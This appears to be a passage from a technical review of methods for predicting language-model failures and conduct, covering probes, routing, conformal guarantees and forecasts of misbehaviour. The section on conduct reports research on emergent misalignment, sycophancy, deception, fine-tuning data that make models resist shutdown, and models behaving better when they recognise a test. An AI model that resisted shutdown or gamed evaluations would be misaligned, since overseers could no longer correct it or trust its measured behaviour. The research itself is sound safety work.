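An embedding describes what a question is about, but it is hard to tell which of its numbers make the question difficult. Zhou and colleagues replace the embedding with ratings that people can interpret. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the amount of material to process. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each step up a scale is meant to indicate that about a tenth as many people could solve the question, but this is an uncalibrated rule of thumb.

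To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated samples of 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

Zhou and colleagues build a matching ability profile for the model being studied. For logical reasoning, for example, they take the questions at each level of logical demand, leave out those with a higher demand on any other scale, and record the share that the model solved. They fit an S-shaped curve to these shares and define the model's ability as the demand level at which the curve predicts it would solve half the questions.

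Comparing the two profiles gives a rough prediction. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, so the model should usually succeed, and it solved 90.5% of them. Problems in the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demand levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model solved 13.3% of them. By the same comparison, lowering the model's quantitative ability to 3 should barely affect its GSM8K results, but lowering it to 1 should cause many failures.

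To estimate the probability of success, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on each question's 19 ratings and whether the model answered it correctly. In an invented example, a question rates 4 for logical reasoning and 1 for natural science. One tree groups it with 50 training questions that rate above 3 for logical reasoning and below 2 for natural science. The model solved 30 of those 50, so this tree's estimate is 0.6. Two other trees group the questions by different ratings and give 0.7 and 0.8. The forest averages the three estimates and predicts a 0.7 probability of success.

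Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared it with a forest that uses word embeddings and with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table, based on their preprint, gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the more accurate models. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates is in brackets.

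| Test questions | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the forest that uses GPT-4o's ratings ranks questions no better than the fine-tuned model, but its probabilities are more accurate. Its predictions also worsen less on new benchmarks. The word embeddings are a weak baseline because they average a fixed list of numbers for each word and ignore word order. The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison, but it took 300 GPU hours for each model studied, while the forest took four seconds once GPT-4o had rated the questions.

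Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The AUROC of predictions from the rated demands fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which leaves too few informative failures for strong models. Later models will fail on even fewer of these questions, so the method will need harder questions and longer scales.

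### Features from the model's activations

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take their features from the model itself. Their pre-answer probe scores a question by its position between two average activations, μ_right for right answers and μ_wrong for wrong ones:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the activation vector for a new question, and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of success. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

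A probe this simple needs few training examples. About 160 trivia questions gave fairly good results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000. The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA and compared it with an assessor trained on embeddings of the same questions, and with the model's stated confidence. The table shows their average AUROCs over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

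| Test questions | Assessor | Stated confidence | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The assessor did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe did better on every other set except GSM8K, where all three methods were close to chance. The models solved between 11% and 44% of the GSM8K problems, so there were plenty of both successes and failures to distinguish.

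A probe trained only on trivia could predict which simple sums a model would get right, which complicates the explanation that facts and arithmetic produce different patterns of correctness. The probe's poor performance on GSM8K may therefore be due more to the several steps each problem takes than to the numbers involved. The activations do contain some information about success on such problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on mathematics problems and reached an average AUROC of 0.84 for one small model on three collections that included GSM8K.

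Variety in the training questions also matters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained other probes on the narrower sets, such as the medal questions. These probes often failed on the other sets, and their directions were mostly unrelated, so each had probably learned cues specific to its own set.

### Why predictors fail on new kinds of questions

An embedding-based assessor can do well on familiar benchmarks by identifying which benchmark a question comes from, because embeddings record topic and style. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of questions correctly on a date-arithmetic benchmark and 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark. On a test set with equal numbers of both, an assessor that gave every date question a score of 0.989 and every chemistry question 0.272 would have an AUROC of 0.88, although it could not distinguish between questions from the same benchmark. The same effect may account for some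 of the 0.84 obtained with the rated demands, and may help explain why the assessors in *PredictaBoard*, which were trained on a single benchmark, did so much worse.

On a new benchmark, the link between topic and success can disappear or reverse. An easy chemistry quiz would resemble the hard chemistry benchmark, so the assessor would give its questions low chances of success. For GPT-4o, an assessor using word embeddings had an AUROC of 0.40 on new benchmarks, which is worse than chance. If the researchers pooled their results across benchmarks, the pooling may explain part of this. Holding out an easy benchmark leaves harder questions for training, so the assessor learns to predict more failures and gives the easy questions lower scores.

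Demand ratings transfer better because a logical step can be equally demanding in a chemistry question and a legal one. Activations can help distinguish questions that have similar embeddings. For example, questions about which country Hungerford or Oxford is in have similar embeddings, but a model that knows only one of these places may process them differently. On the birth-year questions, one small model's correct answers with the highest probe scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. When models replied "I don't know", the scores were mostly among the lowest.

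These predictors are also trained models, so they too have to generalise to new questions. If a question is unlike the training data of both the language model and its predictor, the predictor may give a high score even though the language model is likely to fail. This can happen even when the predictor is well calibrated on questions like those it was trained on. A developer should therefore test the predictor on whole sources left out of its training data, as the studies above did, and could use a distance score on the activations to flag questions unlike any in that data.

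### Longer reasoning

Predicting correctness before the model answers also becomes harder as models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. They trained two probes to predict whether a majority vote of five answers would be right. The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, and the nonlinear probe is a small neural network. The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems, MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025.

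| Reasoning setting | Model's accuracy | Linear probe AUROC | Nonlinear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

As the model became more accurate, the linear probe became worse at predicting the remaining failures. The nonlinear probe recovered much of the loss at the high setting, which suggests the information was still there in a more complicated form. But this is weak evidence, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the model solved all but two of them at the high setting. If the average gives each collection equal weight, a third of the bottom row depends on how the probes ranked those two failures.

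The evidence for the decline itself is stronger. On 2,975 problems from an American school competition, the rank correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high one. The nonlinear probe did worse on these problems, with its correlation falling from 0.44 to 0.11. Some of the decline may be unavoidable, because a stronger model solves more problems on every attempt, which leaves less variation to predict. On programming tasks, where more reasoning barely raised the success rate, the linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

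Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that probes predicted how hard a problem was for students almost equally well at every setting. GPT-OSS-20B's activations thus continued to reflect difficulty for people, even as its failures depended less and less on it. The model also wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, including many that it could reliably solve.

A predictor can run after the model has begun reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a probe on a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same layers four times. After the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for predictions based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

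The probe might only have recognised hard puzzles. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities and basic facts about the question, such as proof length, predicted success about as well as the probe did. To remove the effect of difficulty, the study compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them. A probe that reads only the question could not do this, because it gives every attempt the same score. But there were only 73 pairs, a language model trained on the visible text did about as well, and the same comparison on GSM8K was inconclusive.

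### Asking the model for its confidence

Stated confidence requires no training and no access to activations. In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, it was usually the weakest of the three methods, but its performance varied a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was almost exactly 0.5 on four of the six sets. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, it reached 0.91 on simple sums, compared with 0.84 for the activation probe.

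Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 newer models and model variants recognise the limits of their ability. The test mixed hard questions that have an answer with questions that have none. Each model gave one of three responses rather than a probability: an answer, a reply that the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or a reply that the question was beyond its ability.

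The main score for recognising limits is an F1 score from 0 to 100 that combines two shares. The first is the share of the model's failures on answerable questions that it labelled as beyond its ability. The second is higher when the model used that label less often for questions with no answer.

At recognising their limits on mathematics questions, GPT-5 mini scored 89.5, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 86.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.7. On questions that require many facts, they scored 48.9, 67.4 and 29.0 respectively. On both kinds of question, Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest of the three but was the most accurate of all the models, so a more accurate model did not necessarily recognise its limits better.

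In all five comparisons within the Qwen3 family, the thinking version, which reasons at length before replying, scored lower on mathematics. The largest model's score fell from 84.8 to 0, although its accuracy hardly changed. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning leads models to treat questions as solvable, and then to attribute the failure to the question when they can't find a solution. On the factual questions, three of the five thinking versions scored higher.

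These scores are not comparable with AUROCs. If a model labels a question it could have solved as beyond its ability, the test counts this as a recognised failure, so the F1 score does not penalise excessive caution. The results still suggest that an operator should recheck a model's stated confidence after switching on a thinking mode.

### Choosing between models

Success predictions can also determine which model should answer a question, a practice known as routing. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe for each available model and sent every question to the model with the highest value of

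predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has a predicted chance of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has a chance of 0.95 and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.1, the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the question goes to the expensive model. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.75, and it goes to the cheap one.

The researchers routed between two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings. On MATH, routing matched the 92% accuracy of the high setting at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched that setting's accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, the router selected a small mathematics model, which scored 94.5% for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40 at the high setting. Average scores would have been enough to choose that model. The costs exclude running every candidate model on the question to obtain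 its activations.

Routing can work with weaker predictions than are needed to decide whether to rely on an answer without checking it. When two models have similar accuracy, sending a question to the wrong one often wastes only a little money, but an undetected error in a medical or legal answer may do much more harm. Scores that save a lot of money in routing may therefore still be too weak to flag dangerous errors.

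### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent that fixes a software bug may read dozens of files, run tests and revise its plan before it finishes. If a task has 50 independent steps and each succeeds with probability 0.99, the agent completes the task 61% of the time. With a probability of 0.98 per step, it completes the task only 36% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the predicted success rate of each step therefore becomes an error of about 25 points for the task.

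The steps in an agent's task are not independent. An agent may notice a failed test and repair its mistake, or misunderstand the request at the start and spoil everything that follows. Training a predictor on the outcomes of whole tasks is therefore safer than multiplying predictions for single steps. But each long run provides only one success or failure, so collecting as many outcomes as are used for exam questions would take far more computing time.

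None of the studies above tested their predictors on long agent tasks. Zhou and colleagues left out benchmarks whose questions require long answers or have several acceptable answers, because these are hard to grade automatically. The 2026 benchmark of computer-use agents described earlier covers individual clicks. *PredictaBoard* cites a 2024 report that the failures of a software-engineering agent could not be reliably anticipated, but agents have improved a lot since then.

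The initial request also omits much of what determines the outcome, such as an unexpected error message or a missing file. A predictor given only the request can at best estimate how often the agent succeeds on similar requests. A predictor that updates its estimate after each step could use what the agent has found so far, much as the probe on logic puzzles used the first 48 tokens of reasoning. An operator would also have to check that warnings arrive before the agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

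## Predicting conduct as well as correct answers

An agent can complete a task and still do something its user never wanted. If a user asks it to free up disk space and it deletes the only backup, a test that checks only the free space counts the run as a success. For a general assistant or agent, the safety question is often whether it will act as intended, and many requests have no reference answer to compare its behavior with.

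To predict conduct, a developer first describes a behaviour, such as refusing a request, lying, telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) or helping with something harmful. A judge, usually another language model, marks each response 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The developer can then train a predictor on these marks, much as with right and wrong answers. Predicting failures also requires someone to decide when the behaviour is a fault, because a model should refuse to explain how to make nerve gas but should not refuse to explain table salt.

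The judge's marks depend heavily on its instructions. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, applied two sets of instructions to the same 547,156 answers to medical and do-it-yourself questions. The judge marked 25.4% of the answers as unsafe under one set and 4.3% under the other. Nearly all the disagreements were answers marked as unsafe only under the first set. A forecast that 20% of answers will be unsafe is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

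### Forecasts for a single prompt

Rare behaviours are hard to find by sampling. If one in 1,000 answers to a prompt is deceptive, a developer who samples 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, try to forecast the activations a model will have while it answers, before it produces the first token:

1. Record the activations at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, while it reads a prompt.
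2. Have the model answer the prompt four times, and average the activations over the tokens of each answer.
3. Do this for 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and train a second model to predict the averaged answer activations from the prompt activations.
4. Train a probe to recognise a behaviour from real answer activations, and apply it to the forecast for a new prompt.

This gives each prompt its own score. He and Jiralerspong tested the scores on held-out prompts from WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected chatbot behaviour, against a simpler probe that predicts the behaviour directly from the prompt activations. The scores did better than the probe on all four groups of behaviours, which included self-harm and deception, though some of the gains were small.

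The second model computes the forecast from the prompt activations, so the forecast cannot contain information that they lack. It probably helps because the second model learns from a huge number of answers that nobody has to mark. The test was fairly easy in one respect, since the second model had trained on other WeirdChat prompts. GPT-6 Luna marked the behaviours, and people did little checking.

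Predicting rare behaviours also requires knowing how much the answers vary. Two versions of the method forecast both the average and this variation. When trained only on the ordinary conversations, they overestimated the variance on WeirdChat prompts by a factor of nearly two.

Prompt activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the average answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own prompt activations did. Much of what the method forecasts, such as the topic and format of the answer, may therefore follow from the prompt. It may be harder to forecast whether a particular model will be honest about that topic.

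An agent's decision to use a tool may matter more than the wording of its answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Esakkiraja and colleagues, who read a model's decision to call a tool from its activations before it wrote anything. They could also reverse the decision by altering those activations. A warning based on such a reading would come before the agent acts.

If a model reasons before it responds, a predictor can also use the activations from its reasoning. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, a simple probe on these activations was significantly better than methods that use the reasoning text at predicting whether the final response would be safe.

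### Forecasts for a new kind of input

A probe trained on labelled behaviour may fail on an untested kind of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether one can predict a model's behaviour on a new kind of input from its activations on familiar ones.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, because it contained no strings on which they disagree. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `()))`, but only the counting rule accepts `)(`.

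Each attention head in a transformer gives every earlier symbol a weight, which controls how much that symbol contributes to the head's output. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights, at the end of a string, separated positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones from positions where they did not. In `()))`, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at the third and fourth positions. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 separate these from the first two, while four equal weights do not. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the familiar strings that had both.

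Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head leaned towards the nesting rule on the new strings. But 32% of the models that leaned towards this rule had no such head. The table gives AUROCs for predicting which held-out models would follow the nesting rule.

| Predictor | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
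| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Looking inside a new model adds little if a developer has already tested models with the same settings, but the attention patterns still helped with prediction when the combination of settings was new.

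Li and colleagues then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Some models followed the nesting rule less often after this change. Others followed it more often, so their attention patterns had been making them less likely to follow the rule, even though those patterns predicted that they would. This difference between models appeared when the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, the change tended to make models follow the nesting rule less often.

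A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For "The cat that can swim will sleep", a model should move "will" to the front, but one that learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "can". Attention heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which models would follow the correct rule, with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing this attention pattern barely changed the models' behaviour. An internal pattern can therefore help predict what a model will do even if the model does not rely on it.

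These forecasts cover the class of strings or sentences on which two known rules disagree, and they can miss a rule that nobody has thought of. Eighteen of the one-layer bracket models followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted those that began with an opening bracket, although they did not do this on familiar strings. Li and colleagues had also measured how hundreds of models behaved on the new inputs and could compare them, which a developer with one large model cannot do.

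### Forecasts of a rate in another domain

Developers can produce many versions of a language model with less compute by fine-tuning it in different ways. Mukherjee and colleagues did this to study emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one domain makes a model give bad advice in others. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe medical or extreme-sports advice, and separately on sycophantic legal or medical answers. They varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, and measured how often each fine-tuned model showed the behaviour in several domains.

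The rates in two domains followed roughly the same line for all five models:

Φ⁻¹(rate in new domain) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The researchers fit α and β to models already tested in both domains. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions then has a predicted position of 0.1 for DIY questions, which converts back to a rate of 54%. For a model with a medical rate of 50%, the predicted DIY rate is 31%.

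Mukherjee and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting each line to four of the models and predicting the rates of the fifth. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average rate, and negative for worse ones. For unsafe answers, the median R² over 50 tests was 0.67, and seven scores were negative. For sycophancy, the median over 40 tests was 0.94, and no scores were negative. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours.

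A negative R² does not always mean a large error. For one model's unsafe cooking advice, R² was −6.81 and the error was 14.3 points. R² can fall this far when a model's rates barely vary between training runs, because predicting the model's average rate every time then gives a small error.

The method gives every question in a domain the same score, the predicted average for that domain, so it cannot identify which prompts will cause trouble. It needs the new model's measured rate of bad behaviour in the training domain, and other models' rates in both that domain and the one being predicted. It can save a developer from testing every new version in every domain, but it cannot cover a domain in which nobody has tested any model. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, the measured rates will be too low.

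The line depends on which parts of the model the developer trains. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models with only the first three layers updated to models with only the last three updated. When both gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, the models with updated last layers typically had a rate 28 percentage points lower in other domains. A line fitted to one kind of fine-tuning may therefore predict the results of another poorly.

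### Forecasts from the fine-tuning data

Forecasting a behaviour before fine-tuning would let a developer change the data first. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the training examples through the original model and average their final-token activations at each layer. They then add this average, multiplied by a constant α, to the same model's activations as it answers test prompts, and count how often the behaviour appears. This takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

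They tested it on data that passes on a preference without mentioning it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. People and language models had screened the examples to remove any that seemed related to the preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
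| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The third had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the fourth had the wrong direction.

The forecasts also depend on α. In a test that used harmless instructions as training data, the forecast rate of unsafe responses was 52.1% at α = 2 and 1.1% at α = 3. The true rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the best result, but a developer who has not yet fine-tuned the model cannot know which value is best.

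A person or a language model could instead read the data and guess its effects, but this can be hard even for experts. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business-skill examples that made it less honest, a side effect that came to light only after release. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for more such cases, which found 6,575 small datasets that each raised the rate of one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. Many looked like ordinary training data.

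They showed examples from 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Random guessing scores this high because most of the datasets caused several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct.

These figures are less informative than they look, because about 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more often. Always giving that answer would have beaten the human researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often. When only the behaviour targeted by the search counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This result is better evidence that a language model can predict some side effects from the data.

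These predictions concern a behaviour's average rate over a set of test prompts, and this rate can vary between training runs. When Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, some datasets did not produce their side effect again. When they fine-tuned five other models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five, compared with 53% of those whose effect no AI auditor had guessed.

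### Tracing a trait to training examples

If a forecast is worrying, the developer needs to know which examples to remove. Ordinary influence functions trace one output, and may select examples that merely share its words. *Concept Influence*, a method developed by researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and elsewhere, traces a trait instead. It represents the trait as a direction v in the model's activations, such as one that separates malicious responses from normal ones. It then uses the influence formula with a new output:

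f(θ) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the model's activation vector on a test input x, so f measures how strongly the trait is present. If a training example has a high score, giving it more weight should strengthen the trait.

Two shortcuts avoid the Hessian and need only the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning. Projection difference compares the response in the training data with the response the model would have given anyway:

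score = v · [ a(training response) − a(model's own response) ]

The vector filter leaves out the second term. Suppose v is (1, 0) and two training responses have activations of (3, 2). The model's own responses to the two prompts have activations of (1, 2) and (3, 4). The vector filter scores both examples 3. Projection difference scores them 2 and 0, because the model already shows the trait on the second prompt and has little more to learn. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to write its own responses. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 seconds and the full method 1,170 seconds.

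The researchers checked the rankings by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of normal and harmful examples, then removing the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuning again. A judge scored the resulting models from 0 to 100 for malice. The full method beat ordinary influence functions on all four mixtures. On a mixture containing insecure code, fine-tuning on all the examples gave a score near 1, while fine-tuning on only the highest-ranked examples gave about 10. The shortcuts were less reliable when the training data were far from the test prompts. On school mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

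On real training data, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning a related model, Qwen2-7B, on a public collection of assistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The method can help a developer choose data that reduce a trait on average, but it does not identify the prompts on which the fine-tuned model will still show the trait.

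## From a score to an error guarantee

A success predictor returns a score, and an operator needs a threshold to turn that score into a decision. Suppose a model would fail on 500 of 10,000 inputs, and the operator chooses a threshold that flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes. The flagged inputs are then 400 failures and 950 successes, or 1,350 in total. The other 8,650 inputs contain 100 failures, so their error rate is about 1.2%, compared with 5% for all inputs.

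The same flag gives different results when failures become rarer or more common:

| Failures per 10,000 inputs | Flags raised | Flags that are real failures | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,035 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 1,350 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 2,400 | 67% | 5.3% |

An operator who measured a 1.2% error rate last year may therefore have a 5.3% error rate after a batch of harder inputs arrives, even if the flag still catches 80% of failures. The 80% and the 10% are also estimates from a labelled sample, which may by chance make the flag look better than it is. A guarantee has to allow for that possibility and state which future inputs it covers.

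### A bound on errors among accepted inputs

Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments on selective classification used a method that chooses the threshold and bounds the selective risk at the same time:

1. Collect m labelled inputs that the model did not train on, and sort them by score.
2. Try a threshold near the middle of the list. Count the accepted inputs, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n inputs would have only a small probability δ′:

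   sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. If the true error rate were above b, the probability of a result this good would be less than δ′.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat about log₂ m times.

Each threshold tried adds another chance that a lucky sample will produce a false guarantee, so the method divides δ, the total allowed chance of a false guarantee, by the number of thresholds it tries. With 5,000 labelled inputs, it tries 13.

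The method assumes that the labelled and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and it makes no assumption about the score. If the score is poor, the method flags most inputs or misses the target, but the bound still holds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ at 0.001. Flagging about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, as in the first section, guaranteed an error rate below 1% on the rest. On harder tasks, they had to flag more images. With a target of 2%, they could accept only 21% of CIFAR-100 images and, using a 50-layer network, 26% of ImageNet images. Relaxing the target to 10% raised these shares to 60% and 65%.

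One weakness of this search is that it picks and tests each new threshold on the same examples. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for decisions by language models, avoids this by proposing thresholds on one half of the labelled data and testing them on the other. It starts with the threshold that accepts the fewest inputs, stops at the first one that fails, and uses the last one that passed. Because the order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure, each test can use the full δ. If no threshold passes, the system flags every input.

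### How many test inputs a low error rate requires

If the model makes no errors on the accepted test inputs, the equation in step 3 reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′. With a single threshold fixed in advance and 95% confidence, δ′ is 0.05 and n is roughly 3/b. The table gives the number of accepted test inputs needed to show that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Errors seen | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in a million |
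|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

Flagged inputs do not count towards these totals. If the flag rejects 80% of inputs, finding 3,000 accepted ones takes about 15,000 inputs. Searching over 13 thresholds raises the number of accepted inputs needed from 3,000 to about 5,600. A pathologist labelling one patch a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to label 3 million.

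A model can also meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of handling 3,000 inputs without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. An operator who expects a few errors should plan for a larger sample from the start, because adding inputs until the result looks good would invalidate the guarantee.

### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

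Conformal prediction returns a range or set of answers and guarantees how often it contains the true one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common "split" version. For a numerical prediction it works like this:

1. Train the model on part of the labelled data and keep n examples for calibration.
2. Measure the size of the model's error on each calibration example.
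3. Sort these errors and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, return the model's prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, α is 0.1 and q is the 90th smallest error. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new example with any calibration example would not change the probability of the data. The new error is therefore equally likely to land at any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, so it is no larger than q with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model gets wide ranges. With only eight calibration examples, step 3 requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the range becomes infinite.

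In classification, the method returns a set of labels. The tissue network might return "healthy", "cancerous" or both, and the laboratory could flag every patch that gets both. Even with a guarantee of 90% over all patches, the error rate on the unflagged ones can exceed 10%. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the misses fall on the unflagged patches. If a fifth of the patches are flagged, the error rate on the other 80% can reach 12.5%.

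Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other kinds of loss. The loss must have a known maximum B, and a more cautious setting must never increase the loss on any example. If λ is the level of caution and R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration examples, the method picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term assigns the new example the worst possible loss. If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new example is at most α.

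Angelopoulos and colleagues used this to control what share of a gut polyp's pixels an image model misses, with a target of 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, the average loss on those images must be at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% of the pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. The theorem allows this because, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, its expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the new example. A laboratory has only one calibration set, so its error rate may be above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's kind of bound is stricter because it is designed to fail for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

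Selective risk does not satisfy the condition on the loss, because raising the threshold can increase it, as sometimes happened with the six tissue patches in the first section. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when raising the threshold can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

The laboratory can instead control the share of all patches that are both accepted and wrong, which a higher threshold can only reduce. In the example with 10,000 inputs, this share is 1%. Dividing it by the coverage, 86.5%, gives the selective risk of 1.2%. When coverage is low, the same share means a much higher error rate among accepted inputs, such as 5% at 20% coverage.

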